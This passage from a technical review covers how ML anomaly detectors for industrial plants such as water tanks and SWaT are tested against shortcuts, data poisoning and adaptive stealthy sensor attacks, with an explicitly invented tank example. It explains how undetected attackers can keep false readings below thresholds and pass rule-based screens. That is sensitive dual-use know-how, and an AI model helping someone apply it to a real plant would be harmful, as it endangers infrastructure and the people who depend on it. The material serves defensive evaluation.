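Software that monitors data for drift may miss the poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested this on detectors for networks of internet-connected devices. When the simulated adversary flipped training labels, no drift alarm coincided with a poisoned sample. When it added noise instead, a few alarms did, including one of 24 in one test.

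Training methods that give extreme samples less influence can limit the damage from corrupted data, but they may cause more false alarms. *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection* (Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, 2025) examines a detector of electricity theft that uses data from 200 household meters. Poisoned training data widened the range the detector accepted, so thieves could falsify more without raising an alarm. One robust method reduced the losses, but without poisoning it raised a false alarm about every 45 days, compared with 364 days for a standard method. The researchers assign the value of 364 days when only one false alarm occurs. They recommend a milder robust method, which matched the 364 days and still limited losses better than the standard methods.

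Another option is to clean the data first. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, track how well an autoencoder rebuilds each sample early in training and remove samples that fall in sparse regions. Engineers do not need to know in advance how much of the data is contaminated. In a plant, however, such a filter might also remove data from rare but legitimate operations, such as annual maintenance, and the detector would then raise false alarms when they recurred. It might also keep a long attack like SWaT's 598-minute one, because thousands of similar attack samples could form a dense region.

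## Which tests would reveal a shortcut before deployment?

A shortcut works as long as the test data contains the regularity it depends on. To expose the shortcut, a test has to break that regularity without changing what the detector is supposed to respond to.

This example uses an imaginary detector, and all its numbers are invented. An engineer trained an autoencoder to monitor a water tank with a cross-section of 2 square metres, using data from two weeks of normal winter operation. Its inputs are the water level, inflow, outflow, inlet valve position, states of the two outlet pumps, water temperature and hour of the day. On a benchmark from the same winter, it detects 18 of 20 staged attacks and raises one false alarm every five days.

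The table lists six tests for such a detector, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Sign of a shortcut | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New recording session | date, season, routine | the detector and the kinds of attack | many more false alarms, or fewer attacks caught | whether the plant itself has changed |
| Removal of a suspect feature | one input | the recordings and the training method | equal results on old data, better results on new data | reliance on inputs nobody suspects |
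| Planted shortcut | a meaningless marker in the data | all real readings and the model's design | the score follows the marker | which shortcuts the original detector uses |
| Inconsistent readings | the agreement between readings | each reading's usual range | no alarm | whether the detector checks other relations |
| Unusual normal operation | the routine | the physics and the health of the equipment | an alarm | whether the detector misses attacks |
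| Adaptive evaluation | false readings, fitted to the detector | the detector and the adversary's access | serious harm without an alarm | whether a worse attack exists, or whether a shortcut is to blame |

### New sessions and suspect features

A split by time puts the earlier part of a recording in the training set and the later part in the test set. This keeps most near-copies of test rows out of training. But both parts may still share the same season, sensors and operators, so a separate recording session is a harder test.

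Koistinen and colleagues used both on SWaT. They divided the normal data from 2015 in time order and set the threshold for about one false alarm every three hours. On normal data from 2017, the same detector raised three or four false alarms an hour, and the same few sensors kept causing them. After the researchers reset the threshold with the 2017 data, the false-alarm rate stayed low on recordings from 2019, but the detector no longer caught attacks reliably. This is good evidence that a detector can keep a low false-alarm rate after it has stopped being useful, but weak evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers suspect that the plant's configuration had changed and the 2019 process recordings contain only 11 attacks.

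The results of such a test are easier to interpret as attacks caught and false alarms per day than as an F1 score. When Koistinen and colleagues switched to a threshold that responds only to sudden rises in the anomaly score, F1 on the 2015 data fell from 0.77 to 0.03, even though the number of attacks detected rose from 15 to 20 and the false-positive rate fell from 0.4% to 0.1%. F1 fell because the new threshold typically flags only the start of an attack.

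In June, the imaginary detector raises 30 false alarms a day. The engineer raises the threshold until the rate is back to one every five days. Staff then repeat the 20 attacks, and the detector catches seven.

Water temperature and the hour of the day are the first inputs to suspect, because neither affects how water fills a tank. The engineer can test an input by overwriting it with a typical value in the test data or by retraining the detector without it. Overwriting shows whether the existing detector depends on the input, but it can produce combinations of readings that never occurred in training. Retraining avoids this problem but only shows whether a new detector can work without the input.

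| Retrained without | Winter attacks caught | June attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| hour of the day | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| water temperature | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

All three versions have the same false-alarm rate. The temperature had raised every score and the threshold in June. If removing the temperature had also hurt the winter results, the engineer would have had to consider whether it carried useful information.

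Removing an input can fail to reveal a shortcut when another input substitutes for it, as the groups of port numbers did in the study by Hakim and colleagues. With supervised detectors, engineers can also leave a whole type of attack out of training, as Kus and colleagues did.

### A shortcut planted on purpose

The first two tests depend on a favorable change of season and a good guess. Deliberately planting a shortcut avoids this reliance on luck, because the engineer already knows what the detector should ignore.

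The method comes from research on images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands. In some training sets, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image from the youngest group. They then took images that had no tag and that the network had assigned to another group, and added the tag. Their spurious score is the share of these images that the network now assigned to the youngest group:

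$$\text{score} = P(\text{youngest group after adding the tag} \mid \text{another group before})$$

They counted a network as relying on the tag if the score was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every marker they tested.

An engineer can test a supervised attack detector the same way, by adding a marker to the attack records. A detector trained only on normal data has no attack records to mark, so the engineer has to add a signal that stays constant in normal operation. In the imaginary case, this signal is a meaningless status flag that is 0 throughout training. The engineer sets it to 1 in half of the normal test windows, and the detector raises an alarm on 94% of those windows.

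The result means that this design expects any input that was constant in training to stay constant. The flag is harmless because no real plant has it, but real inputs can cause the same problem, so the engineer searches the training data for ones that never change. One is the second outlet pump, which did not run in the two weeks.

An engineer can also check the tests themselves by planting a flag that acts as a shortcut. If the removal test or an explanation tool cannot find the flag, it is unlikely to find a subtler shortcut.

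### Impossible readings and rare routines

Next, the engineer edits copies of the recordings so that the readings contradict each other. In 50 fillings of the tank, the level reading stays fixed at an ordinary value while the inflow meter shows water coming in. Every reading stays within its usual range, because otherwise a detector that only checks ranges would pass the test.

The detector without the temperature input flags three of the 50. Erba and Tippenhauer found the same weakness in three of four published detectors. The benchmark did not reveal it because most of the staged attacks pushed the level out of range. A range check alone catches 17 of the 20, so a detector could score 18 after learning almost nothing about how the tank works.

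Suppose the engineer retrains the model to predict each minute's change in level from the flows, and it now flags 49 of the 50 frozen readings and still catches 18 of the benchmark attacks. This result covers only the relation between the flows and the level. The engineer would need a separate test for a pump that reports it is running while no water leaves the tank.

Unusual but legitimate operation is the opposite case, because the readings look unfamiliar but agree with each other. Examples are a restart after a power cut, a large draw of water for firefighting, and a switch to the reserve pump. Operators should decide beforehand which of these should raise an alarm. They may well want one if someone drains the tank for cleaning on an unscheduled day.

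Staff carry out ten routines that should not raise an alarm, and five of them do. All five use the second pump. The detector has learned the staff's habit of running the first pump, as the planted flag already suggested. The remedy is to add recordings of the second pump. A detector that never raises an alarm would also pass this test, so a pass means little without the test on frozen readings.

### How much harm can stay hidden?

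An adaptive evaluation is a test in which the simulated adversary knows the defence and adjusts to it. Recall can't distinguish good detectors from bad ones in this test, because it is zero for every detector if the adversary always stays below the threshold.

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed plotting the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, in a variable that matters for safety, against the average time between false alarms. Each detection threshold gives one point on the graph. A detector is better if it allows less deviation at the same average time between false alarms.

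The imaginary tank shows why this can distinguish between detectors when recall cannot. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 1.5 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.8 metres. To cause an overflow, a false reading must therefore be at least 0.3 metres below the true level. Let $r_k$ be the residual in minute $k$, the difference between the reported rise and the rise that the flows imply. Apart from noise, the error in the reported level is the sum of these residuals.

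One version of the detector judges each minute separately and tolerates a residual of 0.02 metres. After $t$ minutes, the hidden error can be at most $0.02t$. Another version keeps a running total of the residuals, subtracts an allowance $b$ of 0.002 metres each minute, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold $\tau$ of 0.05 metres. If there has been no alarm, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} |r_k| \le \tau + bt = 0.05 + 0.002t$$

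Suppose that both versions raise one false alarm a week.

| Version | Recorded attacks caught | Largest hidden error after 15 minutes | Earliest possible overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| each minute separately | 18 of 20 | 0.30 m | 15 minutes |
| running total | 18 of 20 | 0.08 m | 125 minutes |

The benchmark score does not distinguish the two versions, but an operator who checks the tank once an hour would have time to notice the false reading in the second and might not in the first.

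Urbina and colleagues found a similar gap on a working water-treatment testbed. Their linear model of the water's acidity, combined with a running total of its prediction errors, detected every attack in a first round of tests. But an adversary who knew the model and the threshold could still push the pH below 5, acidic enough to damage filter membranes and pipes, without triggering an alarm. More detailed models slowed the adversary down, but none could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely.

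Urbina and colleagues also tried 20 undetected attacks on a tank, which averaged 40 minutes each. As in the imaginary case, the adversary had to hide 0.3 metres. Tests that judged each reading separately allowed a large spill unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. A running total prevented any spill at a setting with 170 minutes between false alarms. They consider that tolerable, but it amounts to eight or nine false alarms a day. The estimate rests on about three alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

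#### Choosing the threshold and the setting

Lowering the detection threshold forces an adaptive adversary to stay closer to normal behaviour and so to do less damage. If the threshold is raised, the adversary can deviate further and do more. Recall on recorded attacks cannot measure this effect, because those attacks do not change in response to the threshold. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests changing the threshold at random from one period to the next, so that the plant is not tied to a single trade-off.

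The time between false alarms is more informative than the false-positive rate. A rate of 0.1% means one false alarm every 17 minutes for a detector that decides once a second, but one about every six weeks for a detector that decides once an hour. Calculated rates may also be too low. In *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019) point out that engineers often assume bell-shaped noise, and that the true false-alarm rate can be much higher if this assumption is wrong. Their method sets a threshold that keeps false alarms below a chosen limit for a whole family of noise distributions. However, a stricter limit lets a hidden adversary do more without triggering an alarm.

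Urbina and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms with data from real plants and harm with simulations, since no single setting is good for measuring both. They suggest testbeds as a compromise, but they could not test some attacks on their own testbed because those attacks would have damaged the pumps by switching them on and off rapidly.

The measure of harm also matters. The largest deviation suits a tank that overflows at a known level. Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson (2018) instead use the probability that critical variables leave a safe region and the expected size of the largest deviation among them. An operator who cares about any breach of a limit would prefer the probability measure.

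The formulas for the two simple checks on the tank give a true upper limit on the hidden error. A neural network rarely has such a formula, so the engineer has to search for damaging inputs, and the worst one found may not be the worst possible. Chebolu and colleagues' visibility margin can help the engineer decide where to search first. Large hidden harm does not prove that the detector uses a shortcut, because a generous tolerance can also let large harm go undetected.

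### Which inputs were behind the alarm?

Water temperature was easy to suspect, but in a plant with hundreds of channels, the engineer needs help deciding which ones to suspect. Attribution methods are meant to help by ranking the inputs by how much each contributed to an alarm. The simplest method ranks the channels by their residuals. Others vary the inputs and record how the output changes, or compute how sensitive the total error is to a tiny change in each input.

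In the most thorough comparison for industrial detectors, *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024), Fung, Zeng and Bauer examined five detectors and eight attribution methods, along with simple ranking by residuals. They used 156 manipulations of single channels: 43 from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 they created in a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. Because they knew which sensor or actuator each manipulation changed, they could check where each method ranked it.

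Ranking by residuals at the moment of the alarm did much worse in the larger comparison than in earlier studies, whose results looked good but came from few attacks. One study located eight of ten attacks on SWaT and did not evaluate the others, and another used only two. The average rank runs from near 0 for the top of the list to 1 for the bottom, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Detector | Manipulated channel ranked first | In the top ten | Average rank |
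|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU network | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM network | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

The first two detectors model each channel separately, so when other equipment responds to a manipulation, they rate its readings just as anomalous as the false reading. The three neural networks model the channels together, but an average rank of 0.187 is still only ninth or tenth place in a plant with 51 channels.

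#### Why timing matters

In one SWaT attack, someone raised the reading of a chemical sensor to 16, and the plant shut down a filtration stage in response. The false reading alone did not trigger an alarm from the GRU network. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when many other readings had also moved, so the list of suspicious channels was long. An alarm can also come too early for good attribution, because the networks analyse the last 50 time steps, and most of those are still normal just after an attack begins.

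Fung and colleagues recomputed the rankings for the best window, which starts exactly when the manipulation starts. The table shows the average rank for the convolutional network. A saliency map is one of the methods based on tiny changes, while SHAP and LEMNA vary the inputs.

| Attribution method | At the alarm | Best window | Best window, attacks the detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.334 |
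| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.106 |

With the right window, LEMNA was the most accurate method, and it was equally accurate for attacks that had raised no alarm. But nobody knows the right window while an attack is under way. Attribution tended to work best between 50 and 99 steps after an attack started, and only ten of the 103 attacks that this network detected produced their first alarm in that range. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend attribution for investigations after an incident, when an engineer can go through the historian's data and try several starting points.

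Residuals located manipulated sensors much better than manipulated actuators. The other methods were excellent on actuators with a continuous setting but poor on those that are only on or off, probably because they treated the two states as ordinary numbers. Small manipulations were harder to locate with every method. A weighted average of residuals, saliency maps and LEMNA was better overall than any one of them.

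Seven people who work with industrial systems rated the usefulness of such lists from 1 to 5. Lists with error rates like those of the weighted average scored at most 3.1, and lists with error rates like those of residuals scored at most 2.1. The raters preferred a list of 10 to 20 channels to a short one that might omit the real cause. Seven people are too few for firm conclusions, but a longer list could at least partly address the false alarms and alerts without context that several of them complained about.

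### Can an explanation reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Identifying the manipulated sensor is a different task from identifying what the detector relies on. If a detector relies on the wrong sensor, a faithful attribution method should rank that sensor first, which would count as an error in the comparison by Fung and colleagues. Testing whether an attribution method can reveal shortcuts therefore requires detectors whose shortcuts are already known.

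Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods on models in which they had planted shortcuts. The methods included heat maps of important pixels, rankings of influential training images, and a measure of reliance on concepts the user names. When the researchers knew what to look for, some methods revealed visible markers such as a hospital tag. Blurred backgrounds were harder to find. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a model without a planted shortcut relied on a marker, which could lead an engineer to discard a good detector.

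They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. None of the explanations helped participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been warned, only the concept method helped, and only for visible markers.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people cannot see it. For each kind of marker, they trained 100 image classifiers with the marker planted as a shortcut and 100 without it. They then tested whether a separate program could identify the kind of classifier from its explanations alone. On one collection of simple shapes, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with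 50% for guessing.

The two results are compatible, because one study measured what people notice and the other measured what a program can extract. The reply is less encouraging for a plant than it sounds, because its program learned from 70 classifiers with the same marker it later had to recognise in others, while an engineer has one detector and does not know what its shortcut looks like. Both studies also used images, and people may find an odd sensor in a ranked list easier or harder to spot than a tag in a picture.

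#### Industrial work since 2025

Newer industrial methods mostly try to locate the attack more precisely. *ShaTS* (2025) adapts SHAP to time series. For a SWaT attack on one pump, it assigned 82% of the importance to that pump, compared with 12% for ordinary SHAP. For an attack on the inlet valve, it wrongly ranked the tank's level sensor first, but that sensor is in the same stage of the plant as the valve, so an operator would still know where to go.

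*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports results separately for each of 36 SWaT attacks. Its method ranked every manipulated channel in the top three for 13 attacks, only some of them for nine, and none for 14. Separate results are more useful than an average because they show how often an operator would start by checking the wrong channels.

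*ASTRO* (2026) follows a weaker practice, using a SHAP plot for one confirmed attack as part of its evidence that the detector learned the right relations between sensors. One well-chosen example can look convincing even if the method fails on most others, as Fung and colleagues' comparison with earlier claims shows.

Other researchers look for disturbed relations between sensors instead of a single sensor responsible for the anomaly. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) identifies which influences between sensors have broken down, but it has not yet been validated on real industrial systems. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) traces an anomaly through the SWaT plant, but separating causes from effects still requires someone who knows the control logic.

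A detector's explanations can reveal that it was right by chance. Koistinen and colleagues trained one version of their detector on summaries of SWaT's network traffic, and it appeared to catch nine attacks. But the explanations consistently pointed to the wrong controllers, so the researchers concluded that the alarms had coincided with the attacks by chance. On process data, the detector caught 20 attacks and pointed to an attacked or directly affected device in 15. The links it highlighted at least partly matched the known causes in 12. The researchers made these judgements themselves and say they are not experts on the plant.

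When Kauffmann and colleagues examined the image detector D2Neighbors, an ordinary heat map was mostly reassuring because it largely highlighted the real defects. They saw that the detector relied on very fine detail only after they broke the map down by level of detail, and they confirmed this by changing the program that shrank the images. Similarly, a ranking by channel could correctly put a tank's level sensor first while the detector relied on that sensor's noise. Engineers should therefore use attributions to identify possible shortcuts, then check them with a removal test or a changed input.

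### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

In its December 2025 guidance, CISA asks operators to test AI systems in stages. The first tests should run on infrastructure built for testing, where rough approximations make tests quick to repeat. Later tests should use more realistic systems, including real hardware connected to a simulation. The AI system should move into the working plant for further tests only after these stages. Operators who buy a system should find out how the vendor tested it.

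CISA also asks operators to understand under what conditions a system gives wrong results, how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the number of false positives compares with the number of real events. Operators should keep validating models in simulated environments, have specialists regularly try to break the system, and add manipulated inputs and poisoned data to their threat models. They should also define how poorly the AI system must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation.

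These are sensible requests, but they are general and voluntary. The guidance does not mention shortcuts or spurious correlations, and it does not include a test against an adversary who adapts to the detector, although a good team of specialists might run one anyway. It encourages operators to explore explanation tools but calls their adequacy for OT an open question. CISA adds that international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office IT, so operators cannot simply turn to them for the missing tests.

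If every stage of testing used winter data, the imaginary detector could meet many of these requests while still relying on its temperature shortcut. Following the guidance on drift might reveal the problem in June, after installation. An operator who already has to ask the vendor about testing could ask for more specific evidence: results from another season, the detector's response to a stuck level reading during filling, and the largest error that can go undetected for an hour.

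## Does building in physical knowledge make detectors harder to fool?

The imaginary tank detector began to catch frozen level readings once the engineer retrained it to predict changes in level from the flows. Physical knowledge does make a detector harder to fool, but only where the plant has the sensors to check the physical relationships involved. Engineers can write this knowledge as process invariants, which is the approach with the most evidence. They can also use it to limit which sensors a model may connect, or to simulate attacks for training.

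### From a plant drawing to an alarm

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection using invariant rules in Industrial Control Systems*, describe how Adepu and Mathur derived rules for SWaT in 2016 from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which lets an engineer deduce things like flow rates and valve opening times. Rules written this way have a physical basis, but Zhu and colleagues consider the work slow, costly and error-prone. Engineers have to repeat it for every plant, and even experienced ones may overlook relations in a complex process.

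The alternative is to mine rules from a recording of normal operation. Nijsse and colleagues fitted tank equations and pump-to-flow rules to 15% of their normal SWaT recording, then used a separate 15% to set the tolerances from the size of the residuals. A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but lets larger errors go undetected.

Tolerances can be tighter if they depend on what the plant is doing. Suppose a flow is 2.4 cubic metres an hour when a pump is on and zero when it is off. A single range must cover 0 to 2.4, so a false reading of 1.2 passes. Separate ranges for "pump on" and "pump off" would both exclude it. *SAIN* (2024) automates this by analysing the PLC program to find the plant's operating states, dividing the recording by state and fitting narrower limits for each. A monitor on the PLC then enforces the limits.

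The simplest alarm goes off whenever any rule is outside its tolerance. Nijsse and colleagues mined nine rules for SWaT, and 0.36% of normal rows broke at least one. At one row every five seconds, that is about 62 rows a day, too many for a live alarm. An engineer could require several consecutive violations, but that would delay the alarm. Nijsse and colleagues instead use the rules to screen training data, and reject a batch only if more than 1% of its rows break a rule.

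### How many attacks do the rules cover?

They applied the same 1% test to each recorded attack.

| Rules | Tank equations | Pump or valve rules | Attacks covered | Share of attack rows in those attacks | Normal rows that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, five | 2 | 3 | 12 of 35 | 10% | 0.21% |
| SWaT, nine | 3 | 6 | 20 of 35 | 82% | 0.36% |
| WADI, seven | 0 | 7 | 3 of 14 | 20% | 0.14% |

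The jump from 10% to 82% comes almost entirely from SWaT's 598-minute attack, which drained water between stages and broke none of the five original rules. Nijsse and colleagues then loosened the mining criteria, accepting tank equations that explain 40% of the variation in level instead of 60%, and one of the added equations failed in 89% of the attack's rows. Because they made this change after seeing which attack the first set had missed, the nine-rule result probably overstates how well the rules would detect new attacks.

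The 1% test is also lenient for short attacks. A five-minute attack has 60 rows, so a single violation is enough for it to count as covered. If violations in normal data occurred independently, about 20% of normal five-minute periods would contain one. They probably cluster, which would lower that share, but a few attacks may still count as covered by chance. Nijsse and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Cho in which mined rules flagged only 13 to 16 of SWaT's 36 attacks.

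### Why unmetered flows set the limit

A tank equation has to account for all the water. Suppose customers draw water from the example tank through a pipe without a meter, at anything from 0 to 0.01 cubic metres a second. The metered inflow is still 0.01 cubic metres a second and the cross-section 2 square metres. In one minute, the level can then honestly rise by anything from

$$\frac{(0.01 - 0.01) \times 60}{2} = 0 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{(0.01 - 0) \times 60}{2} = 0.3 \text{ metres}$$

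A frozen reading shows a rise of zero, which is now a legitimate value, so no tolerance can separate it from a minute of heavy demand. An engineer could estimate demand from the time of day, but that would replace a physical relation with an assumption that demand follows its usual pattern.

The mining program found no reliable tank equation in WADI because consumer demand there is unmetered. HAI's recording has almost no switching and no tank-style balance. The program found no pump or valve rules in it and only three weak equations, which every test batch satisfied. A boiler and turbine also obey physical laws, but checking those laws would take different equations.

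Nijsse and colleagues left SWaT's chemical analysers out of the rule mining because their readings drifted as reagents ran out and probes became dirty. The resulting rules can therefore detect an attack on a chemical reading only if it disturbs a level or a flow.

A mass balance also cannot catch an attack that leaves the readings accurate. If someone opens the inlet until the tank overflows, and every meter reports correctly, the level rises exactly as the flows imply. A limit on the level, though a much cruder check, would catch this attack.

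### Nine thousand rules instead of nine

Zhu and colleagues mine if-then rules much as Feng and colleagues did, from short statements that often occur together. The new part is that a statement about a sensor includes its previous trend as well as its current one, such as "this level has gone from rising slowly to rising fast". For a rule with an "if" part $A$ and a "then" part $B$, the confidence is

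$$C(A \rightarrow B) = \frac{\sigma(A \cup B)}{\sigma(A)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the share of moments at which all the statements in a set are true. Zhu and colleagues keep only rules with a confidence of 1, which never failed in training. They found 9,006 such rules for SWaT and 10,490 for WADI, and checking a new sample against them takes two milliseconds.

Zhu and colleagues compared these rules with Feng and colleagues' earlier rules and with four neural detectors. In this table, a detector counts as finding an attack if it flags more than 5% of the attack's samples.

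| Detector | F1, SWaT | Attacks found, SWaT | F1, WADI | Attacks found, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules by Zhu and colleagues | 0.886 | 21 of 36 | 0.696 | 10 of 15 |
| Rules by Feng and colleagues | 0.857 | 15 of 36 | 0.629 | 11 of 15 |
| LSTM-VAE | 0.855 | 9 of 36 | 0.527 | 6 of 15 |
| USAD | 0.821 | 10 of 36 | 0.489 | 9 of 15 |
| MAD-GAN | 0.814 | 9 of 36 | 0.320 | 12 of 15 |
| TNC | 0.813 | 9 of 36 | 0.504 | 8 of 15 |

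On SWaT, LSTM-VAE nearly matched the new rules on F1 but found fewer than half as many attacks. The neural detectors mostly missed attacks that changed the state of a pump or valve, which the rules explicitly cover. The rules did better even though Zhu and colleagues had set the neural detectors' thresholds to maximise F1 on the test data. The rules' advantage is less clear on WADI, where MAD-GAN found the most attacks, though only 22% of the samples it flagged were from real attacks.

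According to Zhu and colleagues, 12 of the 15 SWaT attacks that their rules missed had no real effect on the plant or did not achieve their goal. The other three involved tank levels. The rules describe how fast a level is rising or falling, but not how full the tank is, so they are weak at detecting an imminent overflow.

Mined rules can detect recorded attacks and still be easy to fool. When Erba and Tippenhauer froze every channel in BATADAL, recall for their version of the Feng rules fell to almost zero. Including the previous trend, as Zhu and colleagues did, might help, but they did not test frozen readings.

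### Mined rules can be shortcuts too

A rule that never failed in a few days of data may describe a law of physics, the controller's program or a coincidence. Zhu and colleagues require a minimum frequency to exclude coincidences, and they also tested allowing rules to fail occasionally in training.

| Minimum confidence | False positives on SWaT | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,783 | 0.886 |
| 0.999 | 9,644 | 0.827 |
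| 0.997 | 14,071 | 0.797 |
| 0.996 | 308,278 | 0.235 |

At a confidence of 0.996, the rules flag roughly 78% of normal samples. The sudden jump suggests that one or a few of the added rules stopped holding in the test period. Requiring a confidence of 1 excludes those rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones will hold if the routine changes.

A rule can detect an attack for a doubtful reason, as one of SWaT's recorded attacks shows. The attacker switched off a pump, and its standby kept the water flowing. This broke Nijsse and colleagues' rule that there is no flow when the first pump is off. But it is physically normal for water to flow from a standby pump. The rule must have held because the first pump did nearly all the pumping in the recording, and an operator who switched to the standby for maintenance would break it too.

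The tank equations have a milder version of this problem. The mining program searches across every flow meter in the plant, so the equations include some flows from unrelated stages. When Nijsse and colleagues removed these flows, the share of variation explained fell by no more than half a percentage point. For one tank, the outflow hardly varied, so the inflow alone predicted the level. That equation would give a false alarm if the outflow changed for a legitimate reason.

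Someone who understands the process therefore needs to review mined rules. A person can review nine equations in an afternoon, but 9,006 rules are too many to check by hand. Zhu and colleagues suggest ranking the rules by importance, mainly so that a detector can check the critical ones first. The ranking would also help a reviewer.

### Switching and wear

When a pump starts, the flow takes a moment to build up, so a rule that expects the full flow would raise a false alarm at every start. Nijsse and colleagues skip their pump and valve rules while equipment is switching. This removes the false alarms but leaves those moments unchecked. In the rules of Zhu and colleagues, each statement includes the previous trend, so one disturbance can cause false alarms in the next stretch of data as well.

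Equipment also wears out. Suppose a pump delivered 2.4 cubic metres an hour when an engineer set its rule, with a tolerance of 0.1. If wear reduces the flow to 2.2, every row of data breaks the rule and raises an alarm until someone adjusts it. Widening the tolerance to 0.3 stops the alarms but allows larger false readings, while refitting the rule to recent data gives an intruder another chance to corrupt that data.

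Still, these false alarms are easier to investigate than a high score from an autoencoder, because the broken rule shows a technician which pump and flow meter have inconsistent readings.

### Screening training data shared between plants

Nijsse and colleagues developed their rules for federated learning, in which the coordinator sees only each plant's model updates. Before the coordinator accepts an update, the plant must prove that its training batch satisfies the rules.

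The screen rejected none of 25 honest batches, ten each from SWaT and WADI and five from BATADAL. In the worst batch, 0.51% of the rows broke a rule, about half the permitted share. Even if the batches were independent, zero rejections in 25 would be compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 11%. Within each dataset, the batches were also consecutive parts of the same plant's recording, so the result is little evidence about plants with different equipment.

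In one test, three of the ten plants were malicious and inserted recorded attacks into their data without trying to hide them from the screen. With nine rules, the screen rejected 57 of 60 such batches over 20 runs. It also rejected all 60 batches of fabricated data, in which pump states no longer matched the flows.

#### An adversary that satisfies the rules

In a separate test, the adversary knew every rule and tolerance and adjusted its sensor readings to comply. The screen then accepted 38 of 60 batches, but the adjustment also made the data less harmful. The table shows mean recall over the 20 runs on the attacks that the adversary wanted to hide, with the coordinator simply averaging the updates.

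| Training | Recall on the targeted attacks |
|---|---|
| honest plants only | 19.8% |
| unadjusted attack data, no screen | 13.3% |
| adjusted attack data, no screen | 17.1% |
| adjusted attack data, with the screen | 18.6% |

Across five ways of combining the updates, the adjustment alone, which forces the adversary to comply with the rules, removed 55% of the damage that unadjusted data had caused. Also rejecting the batches that still broke the rules raised this to 78%, with a 95% interval from 57% to 97%.

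The percentages also make the practical gain look larger than it is. The detector caught only about a fifth of the targeted attack samples to begin with, and the screen brought detection back close to that level. With only five rules, the screen removed 58% of the damage, while the adjustment alone removed 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On BATADAL, all six adjusted batches passed the screen.

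Other simple checks would have rejected some of the adjusted data. In one batch, a flow meter read −62 cubic metres an hour, which a range limit would have excluded. But Nijsse and colleagues did not test an adversary that searches for the most harmful data within the rules, so the 78% could fall as well as rise.

#### The assumption of honest training

The scheme assumes that a plant trains only on the batch it submits. A malicious operator could submit genuine data, pass the screen and then train on different data. Nijsse and colleagues do not solve this problem.

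A cryptographic proof lets a plant show compliance without revealing its readings. The proof checks 32 randomly selected rows out of 1,024 and takes 12 seconds to produce. Honest batches pass 98.5% of the time, and batches with unadjusted replayed attacks fail 99.8% of the time. The proof covers the data but not the training, so until someone finds a practical way to prove both, the coordinator also has to check the updates. The most effective method compares each update with one trained on clean data that the coordinator holds. In a separate test on SWaT without the screen, this method limited the loss of recall to between 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points.

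### Models that may connect only real neighbours

A neural network can normally learn relations between any of its inputs. Designers can use plant drawings to restrict it to relations that have a physical basis. In the tank example, the model would predict the level from the inlet and outlet flows and could not use the water temperature, so the winter shortcut could not arise.

KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a project by security researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, builds in physical knowledge by training a graph model only on connections that exist in the plant. KASTEL reports that the model detects attacks about as well as leading detectors, needs fewer parameters and is more robust to evasion. KASTEL gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

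Restricting a model to real physical connections may have only a limited effect. The pump and valve that always switch together are both connected to the flow meter, so the model can still rely on one and ignore the other. The model also may not use every connection it is allowed. A tank level changes slowly, so a model that can use the level's past values can predict the next second quite well without the flows.

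A map of the pipes may also leave out useful relations. A controller in one stage can start a pump because a tank in another stage is low, so the graph has to include control links. Koistinen and colleagues let their model learn its connections from sensor and network data. This requires no drawings and can find relations that nobody listed, but the model may again learn a habit of operation rather than a physical relation. A reasonable test would compare both designs on frozen and partly replayed readings, where the difference should matter most.

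### Training on generated attacks

Physical knowledge can also come from a simulator or a working machine. Defenders run many artificial attacks on either one, record how the process responds, and train a supervised detector on the results. Unlike edited recordings, these data contain the real consequences of each manipulation.

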